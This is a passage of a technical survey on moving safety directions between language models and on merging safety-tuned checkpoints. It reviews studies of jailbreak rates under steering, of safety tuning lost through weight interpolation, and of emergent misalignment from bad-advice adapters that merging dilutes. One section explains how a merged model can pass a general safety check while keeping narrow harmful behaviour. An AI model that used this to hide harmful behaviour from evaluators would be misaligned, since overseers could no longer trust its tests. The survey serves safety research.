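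Removing unstable features also did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. But the unstable features were active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, so this test could easily miss one that matters only for rare harmful requests. If a search of one SAE finds no "deception" feature, the model may still represent deception in a subspace that the SAE has divided differently.

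#### Features in different models

Comparing SAE features between two language models requires accounting for both the networks' different coordinates and the SAEs' instability. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) pairs features that are active on the same tokens, then compares their relative positions in one model with those in the other.

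For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, one score of the similarity between the models' feature spaces was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. This score ignores rotation and some stretching. A second score, which compares the distances between features and so allows less distortion, was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. The two spaces clearly share some structure, but calling them "the same up to rotation" would overstate the similarity. Both scores also cover only the pairs that remained after filtering, typically about 20% of them.

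### Several explanations for one network

Tools other than SAEs can also give several answers. In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if the data can determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation.

One network has two hidden layers of three units and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler steps compute this function. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is 1, and outputs 1 if either is true.

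Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give every correct answer after the rest is deleted. They found 85, and the units in each circuit could be read consistently as logic gates in 536 ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They found 159 assignments of neurons to steps, including some for each algorithm, in which changing the neurons had exactly the same effect as changing the steps. These competing explanations all describe the same fixed weights, so matching units cannot reconcile them.

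Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits. These are toy models. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may differ, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

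#### Is prediction and control enough?

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. If two accounts of a model's refusals both predict when it will refuse and let a developer change its refusals, the developer can use either. Nanda et al. (2025) defend a pragmatic approach of this kind, which judges interpretability by success on well-chosen practical tasks.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that success on a task supports a wider conclusion only if the task rules out explanations that would fit its results but fail elsewhere. Suppose adding a vector to a model's activations makes the model refuse. This shows that the vector can control refusal on the prompts tested, but not that the model itself uses that vector to decide whether to refuse, or that the vector will work against a new jailbreak. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and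 colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the requirement into the definition of interpretability. One of its conditions is that translating an input into human terms and reasoning from there must give the same result as running the model and translating its output. Joshi and colleagues object that the proposal does not yet connect violations of such conditions to particular failures, and that it may miss structure that people have no concepts for.

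The pragmatic standard seems adequate for a detector used only on the model and kinds of input it was tested on. Those tests don't cover other models, so the detector needs a new test on each model it is moved to.

### Carrying a safety direction through a map

To move a direction between unrelated models, researchers run both on the same texts and fit a map from one set of activations to the other. How the map applies depends on whether the direction is added to activations or used as a probe to read them. Suppose model B's first coordinate is always twice model A's, and their second coordinates are equal. Adding (1, 1) to A's activations then corresponds to adding (2, 1) to B's. But a probe with weights (1, 1) in A must have weights (0.5, 1) in B to give the same score. The two rules agree only when the map is a rotation.

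In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested probing and steering with directions for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using maps fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Steering kept less than probing in 11 of 12 comparisons, though nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. A direction that still detects a concept in a new model may therefore work poorly for steering.

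A flexible map can also make two models look more alike than they are, because it may construct the target's safety direction from whatever input it receives. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore allow only a rotation in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026). They moved a harm detector from Llama 3.1 8B to Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention layers. On the hardest category of prompts, which was held out, the moved detector ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 75% of the time, compared with 78% for Falcon-Mamba's own detector. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, a moved detector scored 33%, below the 50% expected by chance.

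This control shows that the pairing of prompts matters, but the rotation could still mainly be lining up the harmful and harmless groups across the models. A rotation can send any single direction to any other, and Bosco and Srinivasan fitted theirs on both groups together. Mismatching prompts only within each group would test whether the models share any finer structure.

Poppi and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting the map on 27,000 harmless texts, mostly image captions and Wikipedia passages. They computed a safety direction in a language model from pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, mapped it into the text encoder of an image generator, and added it there. The table shows the share of risky prompts that still produced an unsafe image when the direction came from Llama 3.1 8B.

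| Direction added | Flux1-Schnell | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 38.4% | 30.4% |
| Random | 28.1% | 22.2% | 17.1% |
| The target's own | 8.5% | 16.3% | 9.1% |
| Llama's, through a rotation | 3.8% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Llama's, through a general linear map | 11.0% | 17.1% | 10.5% |

The rotation appears to beat the target's own direction on safety, but it also degraded the images more. On Z-Image-Turbo, a standard measure of how far the images depart from a reference set rose from 31.7 to 73.5 with the rotation and to 42.1 with the target's own direction. The general linear map is better evidence of a shared representation, because it came close to the target's own direction in both safety and image quality.

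The random direction cut unsafe images by more than 40% in two of the three generators, so a drop in unsafe output does not by itself show that a direction carried any meaning across. The mapped directions did much better, but they concern unsafe content in image prompts, not whether a chat model refuses. For language models, *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) reports that concept directions moved by a rotation kept much of the effect of directions computed in the target model.

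### A vector that worked without a map

Abu Shairah and colleagues moved a safety direction between two models with no map at all. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B both have residual streams with 5,120 dimensions, so a vector from one fits into the other. The method changes every matrix W that writes to the stream:

W′ = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ

Here ŝ is the safety direction scaled to length 1, w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength. These are the success rates of two sets of jailbreak prompts:

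| Model and test | Unchanged | Own direction | Other model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, DAN | 32.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 14B, WildJailbreak | 81.2% | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| 32B, DAN | 42.0% | 21.7% | 28.7% |
| 32B, WildJailbreak | 83.3% | 72.6% | 76.9% |

If the two models' coordinates were unrelated, the copied vector and the target's own direction should have a cosine of about 0.014. Yet the copied vector improved the 14B model at least as much as that model's own direction did, and improved the 32B model roughly 60–65% as much as its own direction did.

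The models' coordinates may be related. The models come from one developer and their training could have begun in a similar way, or their outlier coordinates could fall in the same places, though Adam alone would not cause that. But partial overlap doesn't easily explain why the 14B model did better with the copied vector than with its own. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that the larger model has a clearer representation of safety. The 14B model's own direction may also have been a poor estimate, or the edit may work with many different vectors.

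The formula gives some reason to take that last possibility seriously. For an input x, w̄ᵀx is the average entry of the layer's output Wx, so the edit adds ŝ multiplied by that average. The average changes if we rotate the stream, and it can be positive or negative, so the edit doesn't push steadily towards refusal.

The paper reports no random-vector control for the transfer and no cosine similarity between the two directions. Scores on general-knowledge tests hardly changed, which is evidence against broad damage. But the transfer experiment did not measure whether the edited models still complied with harmless requests, so they may have refused more requests of every kind. The result is weak evidence that the two Qwen models share coordinates, though it is a good reason to investigate whether they do.

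A few inexpensive tests would help to separate the explanations:

- Compute the cosine between the two safety directions, with and without the largest coordinates.
- Repeat the edit with random vectors of the same length.
- Shuffle the entries of the copied vector, which keeps their sizes but destroys any correspondence between coordinates.
- Count refusals of harmless requests after each edit.

If the shuffled vector worked as well as the original, shared coordinates could not explain the transfer. If the shuffled vector failed and the cosine was well above 0.014, the two models would probably have related coordinates, and a safety direction found in one would be a reasonable starting point for the other.

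## Merging safety-tuned checkpoints that share a base model

Two checkpoints fine-tuned from one base model start with their units in the same order, so people who merge them usually combine the weights without first matching units. Crisostomi treats this as a separate problem from merging networks with different random starts, where the difficulty is finding which units correspond. The difficulty with a shared base is combining several task vectors without losing what each one does. Merged checkpoints sometimes lose their safety tuning. If this happened because units had drifted out of order, matching them before merging would help prevent it.

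### The main merge rules

Let θ₀ be the base weights, θ_i the weights of the i-th fine-tuned checkpoint, and τ_i = θ_i − θ₀ its task vector. *Linear averaging* gives each checkpoint a share w_i, and the shares add up to 1:

θ = Σ w_iθ_i

*Task arithmetic* adds the task vectors to the base:

θ = θ₀ + Σ w_iτ_i

The two rules give the same result when the w_i sum to 1. Task arithmetic also allows other totals, so it can add several updates at full strength or subtract one.

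*TIES* tries to keep updates from cancelling each other:

1. In each task vector, set all but the largest entries to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining entries and note the sign of the total.
3. Average only the nonzero entries with that sign, multiply by a scale λ, and add the result to the base.

*DARE* deletes each entry of a task vector with probability p and enlarges the survivors, so that every entry keeps its value on average:

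θ = θ₀ + Σ w_i (m_i ⊙ τ_i)/(1 − p)

Here m_i is a random list of zeros and ones. DARE-TIES combines the random deletion with the choice of signs.

Suppose two checkpoints have task vectors (6, −4, 1) and (−2, −1, 3). The rules change the base as follows:

| Rule | Change to the base |
|---|---|
| Linear averaging, half each | (2, −2.5, 2) |
| Task arithmetic, both at full strength | (4, −5, 4) |
| TIES, keeping two entries of each, λ = 1 | (6, −4, 3) |
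| DARE, half each, p = 0.5, one random draw | (6, −1, 1) |

Both checkpoints changed the first weight, in opposite directions. When two updates have opposite signs, TIES keeps the one with the larger magnitude, so here it keeps the 6 and discards the −2.

The rules also respond differently to weight symmetries. If we apply the same rotation to the residual stream of both checkpoints and then average them, we get a rotated version of the original average, which computes the same function. TIES lacks this property because it selects individual entries. For example, trimming the update (3, 1) to its largest entry gives (3, 0). If we rotate by 45 degrees first, the update becomes (1.4, 2.8), trimming leaves (0, 2.8), and rotating back gives (2, 2). A developer who merged rotated copies with TIES would therefore get a different model, even though each copy behaves exactly like its original.

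### Why the units normally stay in order

Fine-tuned checkpoints normally keep the base model's order of units. A short calculation shows how far fine-tuning would have to move the weights to change that order. Let u_i be the weights of unit i in the base model, and let r be the largest distance that any unit moves in either fine-tuning run. The two versions of the same unit are then at most 2r apart, while unit i in one checkpoint and a different unit j in the other are at least ‖u_i − u_j‖ − 2r apart. If every pair of units in a layer starts more than 4r apart, no reordering of that layer can bring the checkpoints closer, as long as the neighbouring layers keep their order.

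The toy network's two hidden units have weights (1, 2) and (−1, 3), which are 2.24 apart. The order is safe if neither unit moves by more than 0.56, a quarter of that distance. In a large layer, two units of equal length with unrelated directions are about 1.41 lengths apart, so each could move by about 35% of its length.

Actual fine-tuning can change the weights far less than that. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model, in two separate runs. The cosine between the old and new weights stayed above 0.99987 in every layer, so the change in direction was at most 1.6% of the length of the layer's weight vector. Even if that change were concentrated in a few units of average size, only about 0.2% of the layer's units could have moved by 35%.

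#### The test on Tulu 3

Horoi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They used weights to match the feed-forward units of Tulu 3 to those of Llama 3.1 Instruct, both models with 8 billion parameters. The best permutation was always the identity, which pairs each unit with the unit of the same number. They suggest that the two models had not diverged enough for reordering to help.

This result is unlikely to come from a search that stopped at a poor local optimum. Horoi and colleagues left the residual stream in its existing order, so matching the neurons in each feed-forward layer was a single assignment problem that could be solved exactly. They did not test whether attention heads had changed places.

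They then took a reasoning update from a model that Nvidia had built on Llama 3.1 Instruct and added it to Tulu 3. The table shows the reported average on difficult reasoning tests.

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 29.3 |
| With the reasoning update, no matching | 63.3 |
| With the update, after correcting scale only | 63.6 |
| With the update, after correcting rotation only | 64.5 |
| With the update, after full matching by weights | 64.4 |

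Adding the update directly raised the average by 34 points, and matching by weights added another 1.1. Most of that 1.1-point gain came from two mathematics competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, but the score on a third competition-style test, OlympiadBench, fell from 58.8 to 57.5.

Matching by activations raised the instruction-following score from 59.7 to 80.1, close to Tulu 3's original 83.5, but lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 29.2 to 12.5. That is close to guessing, since MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question. Matching by weights left both scores almost unchanged. Matching by activations may have altered Tulu 3's function, since its rotations are not exact in Llama models. For checkpoints this close, matching can evidently do more harm than good.

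#### Longer training

The correspondence must break down eventually if training continues for long enough. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound on the loss of a plain average:

L(½(θ₁ + θ₂)) − ½(L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)) ≤ (K/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here K is the largest curvature of the loss. Doubling the distance between two checkpoints quadruples the damage the bound allows, though the actual damage may be much smaller. The bound does not depend on why the models are far apart, so an average can fail even when every unit is still in its original position, as happened with many of Juneja and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT models.

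There is little evidence from continued pretraining. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) merged Llama 3 experts, further pretrained in medicine and finance, with a related safety-tuned model. Plain interpolation made the experts much safer with little or no loss on tests of their fields. WIDEN is a merging method for a harder case, in which the base model has had heavy additional training in particular languages. Its development suggests that standard merging rules work poorly on such large updates, but it doesn't show that units have swapped roles. Solving the assignment problem for each feed-forward layer would test for such swaps and take little compute.

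### Strengthening or weakening one update

The simplest merge combines a checkpoint with the model it came from. Since

(1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁ = θ₀ + λτ₁

this merge only scales the update. No second update is present to conflict with it, and the units cannot be mismatched unless fine-tuning itself moved them.

In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) used weight averaging to restore safety lost in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on harmless data for four tasks, then averaged each fine-tuned model's weights with the original's. They used a classifier to count how many of 330 harmful instructions each model followed. The original model followed 1.2%.

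| Fine-tuning task | Obeyed after fine-tuning | Obeyed after merging | Task score: original, fine-tuned, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 4.1% | 0.52, 0.57, 0.57 |
| Reasoning | 14.8% | 6.4% | 0.61, 0.68, 0.69 |
| Code | 11.7% | 4.3% | 0.72, 0.74, 0.75 |
| Using tools | 3.5% | 2.4% | 0.93, 0.96, 0.96 |

Results were best with λ at about 0.5 to 0.6. Roughly half of the update was enough for the full gain on the task, while most of the damage to safety appeared only when more of the update was applied. Farn and colleagues tested only models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on harmless data, so a model fine-tuned on harmful examples might not recover in the same way.

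Farn and colleagues report some puzzling differences between merging rules. On the medical task, the model merged with SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line, followed 24.3% of harmful instructions, compared with 4.1% for the model merged by linear averaging. The arc and the line almost coincide when the weights are nearly parallel, and Choudhary and colleagues found almost no difference between the two rules. Farn and colleagues chose λ separately for each rule based on task performance, which may explain part of the gap.

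#### Weakening the safety tuning

The same arithmetic can remove safety. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, interpolated between base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They wanted to improve *calibration*, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. These are results for Gemma 3 12B:

| Share of the instruction-tuned weights | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | Following instructions | ToxiGen safety score |
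|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 50% | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 90% | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 100% | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

A 50% merge of the base and tuned models is more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent and much better calibrated than the tuned model. But replacing only a tenth of the tuned weights with base weights lowers the safety score by 28 points, while instruction following falls by less than one point. A developer who checked only accuracy and instruction following would miss the drop in safety.

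The drop may be this large partly because of the test. Gemma's score is exactly 43.2 for the base model and for the merges with 10%, 20% and 30% tuned weights, which would happen if all of them gave the same answer to nearly every item. But Qwen2.5 7B had a similar drop, from 82.8 to 58.1.

Hu and colleagues argue that such a merge is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. Their figures for Qwen don't quite support this, since the base model scored 60.3 for safety and every merge scored between 57.8 and 59.3. Most of the Qwen merges also did slightly better than both parents on a test of hazardous knowledge. These differences are small, but a model whose weights lie on the line between its parents' weights need not behave like something between them, and the gain in accuracy over both parents depends on this.

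### Combining two updates

The updates from two fine-tuned checkpoints can interfere with each other when merged. An early study, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud et al., 2024), showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the safety of the merged model. Later studies have tried to control how much each parent contributes.

#### Replacing only some layers

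Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, train a separate LoRA adapter on safe answers to harmful requests and mix it into a fine-tuned model only where the fine-tuning seems to have damaged safety. For each layer, let V be the weights of the safety-tuned model minus those of its base, and let ΔW be the fine-tuning update. The method computes

C = VVᵀ/‖V‖ and ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW)

If ρ is below a threshold, usually 0.6 to 0.8, the layer's update becomes αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_safe, where ΔW_safe comes from the safety adapter. Otherwise the update stays the same.

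After fine-tuning on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave harmful answers to 28.3% of the requests in one benchmark, up from 11.3%. SafeMERGE, which merges only selected layers, lowered this to 8.8%, and accuracy on the mathematics was 78.5%, compared with 78.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Merging the whole fine-tuned model with the original lowered the harmful rate to 13.5%. Results for Llama 2 and two Qwen models were similar. Linear averaging was the most reliable rule for merging the selected layers, while TIES worked in one setting and failed in others.

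Reversing the sign of ΔW also reverses the sign of CΔW, so ρ, the cosine between them, stays the same. An update that exactly undoes the safety tuning therefore gets the same ρ as one that repeats it. This means the test cannot catch updates that oppose the safety direction, although Djuhera and colleagues describe it as doing so. The improvement in safety is real, but it may come more from the added safety adapter than from the choice of layers. Replacing the same number of layers at random would help show which matters more.

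#### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) compares merging with the more usual approach of training one model on mixed data. Yang, Jin and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on preference data for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness or pairs of these, then merged the copies with 12 existing rules and one of their own, RESM. RESM splits each update into singular components, reduces the overlap between the components of different updates, and gives more weight to models with unusually large changes.

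On Llama 3, the average relative improvement across the three goals was 15.0% for RESM, 10.2% for the best data mixture, 7.4% for plain averaging and 0.5% for TIES. On Mistral, it was 3.4% for RESM, 1.5% for the best data mixture and almost zero for plain averaging.

Most of the gain on Llama came from refusing fewer harmless requests rather than more harmful ones. The harmlessness score averages a safety benchmark with OR-Bench, which tests for wrongful refusals. RESM raised the OR-Bench score from 27.0 to 69.3, while the safety score fell from 91.2 to 89.9. On Mistral, both scores rose by about six points.

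The same distinction affects another of their findings, that training for honesty and training for harmlessness weaken each other. After honesty training, both models did better on the safety benchmark and worse on OR-Bench. At least in that direction, the apparent loss of harmlessness was over-refusal.

Each expert's share of a merge also depends on what the developer chooses to measure. *SLIM* (2026) looks for the shares that maximise an average of scores for instructions, mathematics, code, languages and safety. When safety counted as much as each of the others, the safety expert's share was 0.26 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B. When safety counted half as much, its predicted share fell to 0.16 in Gemma and 0 in Llama.

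#### Two safety skills that did not combine

Choudhary and colleagues merged two safety-tuned models, giving each equal weight. One graded medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm, and the other refused jailbreaks.

| Model | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
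| Refusal model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Merging preserved the models' refusal behavior but not their ability to grade prompts. Random grades would be right about 25% of the time, so the merged models probably gave no grade to most prompts.

The two updates had a cosine of only 0.011, which Choudhary and colleagues take as evidence that they did not point in opposite directions. They instead cite the difference in size. The refusal update was four to five times as long as the grading update in every layer, and TIES resolved 73.5% of the sign conflicts in its favor.

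To test the effect of update size, they retrained the refusal model on about as many examples as the grading model had seen, which made its update smaller. Linear averaging still gave only 10.5% correct grades, and refusals fell to 58.8%. DARE-TIES reversed which behavior it favored, giving 20.0% correct grades and 29.2% refusals. Update size clearly matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because grading stayed poor even with a smaller refusal update.

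A near-zero cosine similarity between two weight updates is normal in high-dimensional space and doesn't rule out conflict, because the updates can still favor different outputs for the same prompt. For example, the merged model's reply to a harmful medical prompt can begin with a grade or a refusal, depending on which tendency is stronger.

### When a parent is misaligned

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied how merging affects emergent misalignment. They used LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Each adapter makes the model give bad advice in that field, and also makes it broadly misaligned, so that it gives harmful answers to unrelated questions such as what it would do if it ruled the world. A language model judged the answers, and agreed with a human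 annotator on 90% of a small sample.

Zhou and Rodolà mixed each adapter with a second one:

ΔW(λ) = (1 − λ)ΔW_first + λΔW_second

When the second adapter was also misaligned, the baseline for the merged model was a straight-line interpolation between its parents' rates of misalignment. When the second adapter was benign, the baseline was the misaligned parent alone. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained.

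| Share of the second adapter | Qwen, second also misaligned | Qwen, second benign | Llama, second also misaligned | Llama, second benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 20% | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |
| 60% | 96% | 0% | 91% | 0% |

Merging two misaligned adapters with different narrow skills preserved 83–96% of their shared misalignment, but almost none remained when a misaligned adapter was merged in equal proportions with a benign one.

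Merging in a benign adapter reduced the narrow skill less than the broad misalignment. In the Qwen model trained on bad medical advice, a 40% share of the benign adapter left 10% of the broad misalignment but 37% of the bad medical advice. Across four misaligned adapters and seven mixing levels, the narrow skill survived significantly better than the broad misalignment in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly worse in none. Two other benign adapters, tested on Llama, showed the same pattern.

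In most of these tests, Zhou and Rodolà scaled the benign adapter to the same size as the harmful one. Without this scaling, a mathematics adapter gave similar results, but 10% of a strongly aligned retrieval adapter removed both kinds of harm. The benign adapter's size and content therefore matter as much as its nominal share.

#### How such a merge passes a safety check

Suppose a misaligned model gives harmful answers to 30% of general questions and 40% of medical ones. If a merge keeps 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the harmful medical behavior, those rates fall to 3% and about 15%. An evaluator who asks only 50 general questions would then have a 22% chance of seeing no harmful answers and could miss the remaining medical failures.

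Broad misalignment often alerts people to a problem, because a general test can find it without anyone knowing what the model was trained on. Merging removes this warning sign before it removes the harm, and the gap is largest when the benign adapter makes up a moderate share of the mix. At an equal mix, the narrow skill had also nearly disappeared.

Merging rules designed to reduce interference can widen the gap between how much narrow skill and how much broad misalignment survives. When the benign adapter made up 20% of the merge in Qwen, linear averaging kept 70% of the narrow skill and 55% of the broad misalignment, while TIES kept 50% and 26%. The TIES merge would look much safer on a general test but still give half as much bad medical advice as before. A safety check for a merged model therefore needs questions from the fields each parent was trained in, and the person doing the merge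 may not know what those fields are.

#### Abilities that no merge produced

Zhou and Rodolà also tested merging when neither parent had much of the ability in question. They used *activation oracles*, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. In 23.7% of cases, an oracle trained on two tasks together could name a secret word that another model was hiding. Oracles trained on either task alone did so in at most 9.5% of cases, and merges of these single-task oracles did so in 6.2% to 12.6%.

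This is partly because a weighted merge of two updates can only produce combinations of those updates, and the best combination captured 37% of the squared length of the jointly trained update. An auditing tool built by merging specialists should therefore not be expected to match one trained on all the tasks together. The result offers less reassurance about harmful abilities, because one example can't show that merging never creates them.

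### Mismatch, conflict or dilution

Mismatched units can't explain the results of Zhou and Rodolà. They froze the base weights, so both adapters used the same coordinates from the start, and misalignment that both parents shared survived merging almost intact. Choudhary and colleagues retrained every weight, but their layers moved only a small fraction of the distance that a useful reordering would require.

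Dilution explains more of the loss than conflict with the second adapter does. In another experiment, Zhou and Rodolà deleted randomly chosen entries of a misaligned adapter without replacing them. If conflict caused most of the loss, deletion should do less damage than mixing. The table compares deletion and mixing at equal remaining strength.

| Share of the harmful update left | Qwen, mixed with a benign adapter | Qwen, rest deleted at random | Llama, mixed with a benign adapter | Llama, rest deleted at random |
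|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 51% | 48% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The percentages for broad misalignment are nearly the same with and without a partner, though they are somewhat noisy. A second run of the first Qwen mix kept 36% instead of 51%. Still, weakening the update seems enough to produce the whole effect. DARE supports this reading. It also deletes entries at random but enlarges the others to compensate, and it preserved about as much misalignment as linear averaging.

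Zhou and Rodolà reach a somewhat different conclusion, that an update's direction matters and its size doesn't. They base this on a test in Qwen, where keeping the largest 25% of the update's entries preserved 74% of the broad misalignment and keeping a random 25% preserved none. But the largest 25% hold far more than a quarter of the update's squared length, about 72% if the entries are normally distributed. How much of the update remains along its original direction could therefore explain both results.

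Safety tuning is also an update, and it appears to fade in the same way. When Hu and colleagues diluted it with base weights, the safety score fell well before instruction following did. Farn and colleagues restored safety by diluting the harmful side effects of fine-tuning. Neither experiment involved a second update, so conflict between updates could not have been the cause.

Conflict probably contributes when two updates call for different replies to the same prompt, as with grading and refusal. To separate conflict from dilution, Choudhary and colleagues could apply half of the grading update to the starting model without the refusal update. If grading still collapsed, dilution would be responsible, and a larger weight for the grading update might restore it. If grading survived, the refusal update must have suppressed it, and the developer would do better to train one model on both tasks.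 Reordering units would not help in either case.

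## Carrying fine-tuned behaviour to a different base model

Suppose a team has a safety-tuned model and wants to move to a new base model, which another group trained from different random weights. The team could repeat its safety tuning on the new base, or add its existing task vector to the new weights. Adding the vector takes seconds and needs no data, but it usually fails because the new base has its units in a different order.

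### Where the update lands

In the toy network f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x), suppose fine-tuning lowers the second output weight from 3 to 1 and changes nothing else. The task vector for the output weights is then (0, −2). Let the new base be a copy of the original network with its two hidden units swapped, so that its first unit handles negative inputs.

| Model | Output weights | Output at x = 4 | Output at x = −4 |
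|---|---|---|---|
| Old base | (2, 3) | 8 | 12 |
| Old base, fine-tuned | (2, 1) | 8 | 4 |
| New base | (3, 2) | 8 | 12 |
| New base plus task vector | (3, 0) | 0 | 12 |
| New base plus reordered task vector | (1, 2) | 8 | 4 |

Plain addition leaves the response to negative inputs at full strength and removes the response to positive ones. If the negative inputs represented harmful requests, the new model would answer those as before and fail on ordinary ones.

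Reordering the task vector τ along with the units fixes this. If a transformation π turns the old base θ_A into the new base θ_B, then

π(θ_A + τ) = π(θ_A) + π(τ) = θ_B + π(τ)

because reordering and rotation act linearly on the weights. The right-hand side computes the same function as the old tuned model. Real base models are never exact copies of each other, so π(τ) can only approximate the update that fine-tuning the new base would have produced.

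### Permuting the task vector

Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, turned this idea into a method called TransFusion. It compares only the weights of the two bases and needs no data:

1. Pair the attention heads. For each head, compute the singular values of its query, key and value matrices. Two heads are close if these lists are close, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. Singular values don't depend on the order of the entries inside a head, which is still unknown at this stage.
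2. Within each pair of heads, reorder the entries to maximise the dot product of the weights. Feed-forward units go through the usual weight matching.
3. Reconcile the residual stream. Each layer has its own permutation, so its output may be in a different order from the stream it joins. TransFusion inserts a reordering into the path that carries the stream past the layer, so that the two agree when they are added.

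The reordering in the third step preserves the permuted model's function, but an ordinary transformer keeps its residual stream in one order throughout. If the permutations differ between layers, the layers' updates reach the new model in inconsistent coordinates.

The main test used CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP can classify pictures by comparing them with written class names. The two base models had the same architecture but different training data. The first row gives the new base model's accuracy, and the other rows give changes in percentage points.

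| | Satellite images | Textures | Traffic signs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New base | 49.0% | 47.5% | 43.4% | 46.0% |
| Plain addition | −7.6 | −0.2 | −5.4 | −22.0 |
| Permuted by the method of Ainsworth and colleagues | +1.0 | −0.9 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Permuted by TransFusion | +5.0 | +0.2 | +1.1 | +3.6 |

The original fine-tuned models scored above 95% on every task except textures, so TransFusion recovered at most about a tenth of the possible gain. It succeeded more clearly at preserving general ability. On a separate set of pictures that tests this, plain addition lowered the score by up to 16.5 points, while TransFusion lowered it by less than half a point.

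Plain addition did better when Rinaldi and colleagues fitted a separate strength for each layer, using ten labelled examples per class. It then gained 7.9 points on satellite images and 4.7 on traffic signs, while the permuted update gained 10.0 and 6.8. On house numbers, plain addition still lost 16.0 points, while the permuted update gained 10.5.

### Learning a rotation from examples

A permutation may be too restrictive a map between two transformers. Kawamoto, Endo and Kera (2025), in *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment*, replace each layer's update ΔW with

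UᵀΔW U

where U is close to a rotation. They start with U as the identity and train it on labelled examples of the task, with a penalty for departing from a true rotation. The rotated update keeps its length and rank, so an update from a LoRA adapter stays low-rank.

One experiment moved fine-tuning updates for eight image tasks from one CLIP model to another, using 100 images per task, and added all eight to the new base at once. Average accuracy was 51.8% for the new base alone, 51.5% after adding the updates unrotated, and 71.9% after adding the rotated updates. Fine-tuning the new base on the same images gave 72.9%.

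It is hard to tell how much of the 20-point gain came from the old updates, because a rotation of a 768-dimensional space has 294,528 free angles, and training adjusted them with the same labels that fine-tuning used. Repeating the experiment with random updates of the same length would show whether the old ones mattered. Using one U on both sides is also questionable, since a query matrix maps the residual stream to a head's own space, and the two spaces need not rotate together.

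### Masking without matching

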